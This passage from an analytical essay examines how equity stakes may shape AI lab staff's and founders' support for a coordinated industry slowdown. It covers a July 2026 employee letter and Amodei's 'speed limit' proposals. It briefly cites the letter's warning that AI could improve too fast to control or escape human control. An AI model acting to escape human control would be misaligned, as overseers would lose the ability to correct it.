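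Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna, have gone further than the founders to avoid personal gain. They invested early in Anthropic and fund AI safety work, among other causes, through Coefficient Giving. Pollard reports that their spokesperson told the New York Times the couple had moved their whole stake into a nonprofit in 2025 so that they would not profit from it themselves. That answers the charge that they support certain policies to get rich. But if the nonprofit keeps the shares and they rise in value, it will have more to give away.

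A donor-advised fund that sells its Anthropic shares and diversifies no longer depends on one company's fortunes, and neither do the charities it supports. Anthropic's staff cannot do this with most of their shares before the spring. Once they can, how quickly their funds sell will be a better guide to whether the conflict of interest remains than the size of the original pledge. The Public Benefit Fund has a reason to keep its shares, because its largest future additions depend on a rising share price.

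Even with matching, such motives matter little when one employee signs a letter. They matter more for the founders, who negotiate with governments and hold most of the votes. A founder with a 1-in-100 chance of deciding the outcome of the same 2% rule would have an expected personal stake of $800,000 after honouring the pledge, and the founder's causes would have an expected stake of $3.2 million.

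Anthropic has told investors that it will sometimes accept such costs. In its prospectus, it disclosed that protecting its models from theft had delayed the training of a leading model by more than a month, and warned that safety measures could slow its growth, EconoTimes reported. Mowshowitz nevertheless thinks the company played down both the dangers of AI and its willingness to pay for safety, to sound like a normal business. He also notes that it does not intend to slow down on its own, though Amodei has called for the whole industry to slow down. A rule that binds every developer would cost Anthropic's shareholders less than if Anthropic slowed down alone, because competitors could not use the delay to overtake it. Staff who support such a rule may be acting on principle, but those who own shares also have a financial reason to prefer it to Anthropic slowing down alone.

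## The July 2026 employees' letter on slowing AI development

On July 28, 2026, more than 1,100 employees of competing AI companies asked the US government to help make it possible to slow the whole industry at once. Many of them held equity whose value depended on rapid progress. Signing carried little risk for them, though, because the request was vague, their own bosses also signed, and nobody could tell whether a slowdown would raise or lower the value of their shares.

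### What the signers asked for

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026) warns that AI companies may be close to automating AI research, and that AI could then improve too fast for anyone to understand or control. The signers think industry and governments "may need the option to buy time" to deal with new risks and strengthen oversight. They write that each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world lacks the means to slow everyone together. Their only request is that the US government "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" for a coordinated slowdown.

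They do not describe these tools. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that AI companies want neutral, government-backed guidance that can verify a slowdown and hold everyone to the same rules at the same time. Some experts have suggested something like nuclear arms control.

The signers also set no conditions for using the tools. They do not say at what level of capability development should slow, who would decide, or how long the delay would last. They endorse no law and do not ask any company to slow down now. This allowed people who wanted a slowdown soon to sign the same text as people who only wanted the option. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, had talked to many signers and told Nolan that "they don't want a pause". But Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote in a comment beside his signature that "we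 must coordinate to slow down the race".

### Who signed

The letter had 1,134 signers on its first day, according to Stan's *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (2026). Nolan reported more than 1,200 a day later, and the blogger Simon Willison (2026) counted 1,324 in an August 2 post. Most of the prominent names came from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, but staff of smaller developers such as Thinking Machines and Inherent Laboratories also signed, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026).

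The letter's website gives no totals by company. Of the 20 signers it lists first, eight work at Anthropic, four at Google, three at OpenAI, three at Meta, one at Thinking Machines and one at the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI. The list starts with well-known people, so the first 20 are a poor guide to where the other thousand or so work.

Dario Amodei and at least four of his Anthropic co-founders signed the letter. Other signatories include Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist; Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer; Shengjia Zhao, Meta AI's chief scientist; and Jasjeet Sekhon, Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer. Willison also lists Ilya Sutskever, who now works at a competitor, Safe Superintelligence, but still had a stake in OpenAI when he testified in October 2025.

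Two weeks before the letter, Guggenheim (2026) described many OpenAI and Anthropic employees as "soon-to-be billionaires and decamillionaires" in *AI & Tech Brief*, a Washington Post newsletter. The signers whose comments appear most prominently on the letter's website wrote about safety and competition, and none mentioned their own shares. Shantanu Jain of OpenAI came closest when he observed that individual corporations and countries have an interest in pushing ahead, but he did not extend the point to their employees.

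### What a slowdown could do to the shares

A slowdown would lower the value of shares if it postponed profits. Suppose an international agreement delayed all of a company's profits by a year, and investors discount future profits by 15% a year. The shares would lose about 13% of their value, which is $1.4 million for an employee with $11 million of stock. A six-month delay would cost the same employee about $740,000. The real losses would probably be smaller, because the company could keep selling its existing models.

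It could also spend less. Developers train new models so often partly because their competitors do, and if all of them trained less often, each could keep its position for less money. The investment strategist Billy Leung, quoted on a Chinese financial news site (Li Jia 2026, *AI开发放缓=资本开支见顶？答案未必悲观*), argued that companies might then turn from building to earning money from what they had built. A Wall Street veteran cited in *An AI slowdown that takes some air out of the exuberance* (Ma 2026) thinks a slowdown could make the boom last longer. But a company can't save as easily if it has already promised to spend the money, and Anthropic had $900.9 billion in infrastructure commitments when it listed.

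A slowdown would preserve the leading companies' advantage if it held every developer to the same reduced pace, but it could let others catch up if it delayed only the most advanced models. Parekh relays Amodei's estimate that the leading American companies are usually only a few months apart and that China is seldom more than six to twelve months behind them. A year's delay that bound only American companies could therefore eliminate their lead over Chinese ones.

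Shareholders could gain if the delay made a disaster less likely. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an AI catastrophe makes the shares worthless. An employee who cared only about money would break even on the six-month delay if it cut that chance to about 3.5%. The one-year delay would lose the employee money even if it eliminated the danger, because a certain loss of 13% is worse than a 10% chance of losing everything. On these numbers, self-interest might justify a short slowdown but not a long one, unless the employee thought a catastrophe was more than 10% likely or expected large savings.

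Amodei called for slower AI development on Saturday, September 12, and the other three of the four biggest AI developers endorsed the idea within nine hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). On Monday the chipmaker Nvidia fell more than 3%, while Meta, Microsoft and Alphabet rose. *Wall Street's AI doomsday trade is here* (Roytburg, 2026) explains that investors were starting to separate companies that need endless spending on AI from those that could profit by cutting it. The letter's signers at Google and Meta may therefore have been asking for something that would raise the price of their stock, though one day's trading is weak evidence.

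OpenAI and Anthropic had no quoted share price that day. Chuck Carlson, who runs an investment firm, told Reuters that a voluntary pause would raise doubts about both companies' valuations, and that shareholders would demand growth once the companies went public. But Erik Kratz, another investment manager, expected a credible safety framework to make long-term projects easier to finance. An employee could therefore have found professional support for either view.

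### How much a signature reveals

About ten times as many people signed on the first day as had signed the 2024 letter supporting SB 1047, and by 2026 many of them had far more money at stake. But each signature is less informative, because signers had little reason to fear being excluded from a tender offer for endorsing what their company endorsed. In 2024, 37 employees publicly contradicted companies that were lobbying against a bill already on the governor's desk, whereas Anthropic employees who signed in 2026 were agreeing with their chief executive. OpenAI accepted in its own statement, quoted by thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, that the world might one day need to slow AI development, and it offered to help build the means to do so.

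A loss through the share price was also unlikely. The government would first have to agree, the effort would have to produce something that worked, and governments would then have to use it. If the government agreed and each of the other two steps had a 1-in-5 chance, an eventual one-year delay would have an expected cost of about $57,000 to someone with $11 million of stock. A law certain to lower the company's value by 2% would cost the same person $220,000. The $57,000 is for the letter as a whole, and one signature among 1,134 added almost nothing to its chance of success.

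Any pressure on Anthropic employees was probably to sign, but it cannot have been overwhelming. The company had roughly 5,300 employees by November, so even if all 1,324 signers had worked there, they would have been only a quarter of its staff. By comparison, 97% of OpenAI's employees signed the 2023 letter demanding Sam Altman's return. The 2026 signers were also as self-selected as those of 2024.

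The letter counts against one simple account of motivated reasoning, in which people with a fortune in AI persuade themselves that it is safe. Pachocki, Amodei and hundreds of their colleagues signed a warning that AI could escape human control. If money has distorted their thinking, it has done so more subtly, perhaps by making a slowdown seem necessary only later, or only if everyone else slows down too.

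That last condition rests on a respectable argument. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies' position to a prisoner's dilemma, in which all of them might be better off if everyone slowed down, but each does better by racing, whatever the others do. Someone who believes this can sincerely want a binding agreement and still keep working on the next model. The argument is also convenient for shareholders, because it lets them support safety in principle without giving anything up until governments act.

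### Amodei's proposals and the charge of regulatory capture

In September, Amodei (2026) turned the general request into specific plans. *We Must Pace the Frontier* proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company, that democratic governments and companies agree on limits to the pace of progress, and that the United States seek an understanding with China. Anthropic adopted the first proposal immediately. Amodei wrote that a coordinated slowdown would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

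On November 30, eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei proposed a federal law. According to Parekh's summary, it has five parts and would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. These companies would have to assess the risks whenever they began training a new frontier model or using it internally, and let evaluators work inside the company. Government or licensed testers could block a release or a training run. Companies would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help improve the next one. They could not go ahead with models above certain levels of capability without matching progress on safety. Amodei still rejects a general pause as "both infeasible and undesirable" (*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, 2026).

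David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council on science and technology, called the plan "regulatory capture". *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) quotes his argument that it involves "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" but companies making small custom models cannot. Sacks had nonetheless told the companies in September to slow down without asking for anything in return, and had argued for product liability instead of a system of approvals, according to *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026).

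Critics with very different politics shared his suspicion. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, wants regulation but does not want Anthropic and OpenAI to design it. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to list its shares when Amodei asked everyone to slow down. Li reports that the investor Michael Burry went further and suggested the companies' warnings might be hype intended to hide slowing growth. Anthropic's revenue growth did slow that quarter, but investors knew this before the shares went on sale, so the warnings would have done little to hide it. The arguments quoted here all concern the companies' interests, not what ordinary staff stood to gain from their equity.

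VandeHei and Allen answer Sacks with a point safety advocates have long made, that small models are dangerous too, especially those that people can download and alter. But that is a reason to regulate small developers, which would not ease his worry about their costs. A better answer is that Amodei's law would exempt them, which is evidence against the charge that Anthropic wants to burden start-ups. The charge still has some force in the case of start-ups that hope to reach the frontier, since they would face the full cost of testing just as they began to threaten the leading companies.

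Supporters can also point out that the rules would burden the leading companies. Anthropic has voluntarily started to take on some of these burdens. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, reports that the company postponed the first stage of training its next models by at least six weeks, paused the general release of new frontier models, and was moving more than 100 technical staff to safety and security work. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race. He also maintains that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue for its mission, though he is not a neutral judge of that.

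However, Anthropic already had evaluators in place, so a law requiring them would mainly burden companies that did not. The waiting period is a better test of sincerity, because Anthropic has adopted only 14 days, and the law Amodei wants would require four to six times as long. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), a Reuters report, attributes the difference to pressure from competition and investors. Amodei calls the 14 days an experiment that may grow longer. Meanwhile, ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) describes Anthropic as developing AI twice as quickly as the year before.

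Anthropic's stock was up about 8% in early trading on the day of the November announcement, which would have added $880,000 to an $11 million holding. Parekh links the rise to the news, but the shares had fallen about as much in a single day the week before, so it may have been a coincidence. If investors did welcome the plan, Anthropic's staff gave up nothing by supporting it.

Some employees want much more than Amodei does. VandeHei and Allen report that many people at OpenAI and Anthropic think their companies' most powerful internal models can no longer be safely released, and that some want to stop training new ones. Stopping training at Anthropic would halt the business just after it had listed, while most staff shares were still locked up. The report gives no names or numbers, so readers cannot tell from it how common the view is. But unlike most people who signed the July letter,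 these employees disagree with their chief executive and could lose a large part of their wealth if they got what they want.
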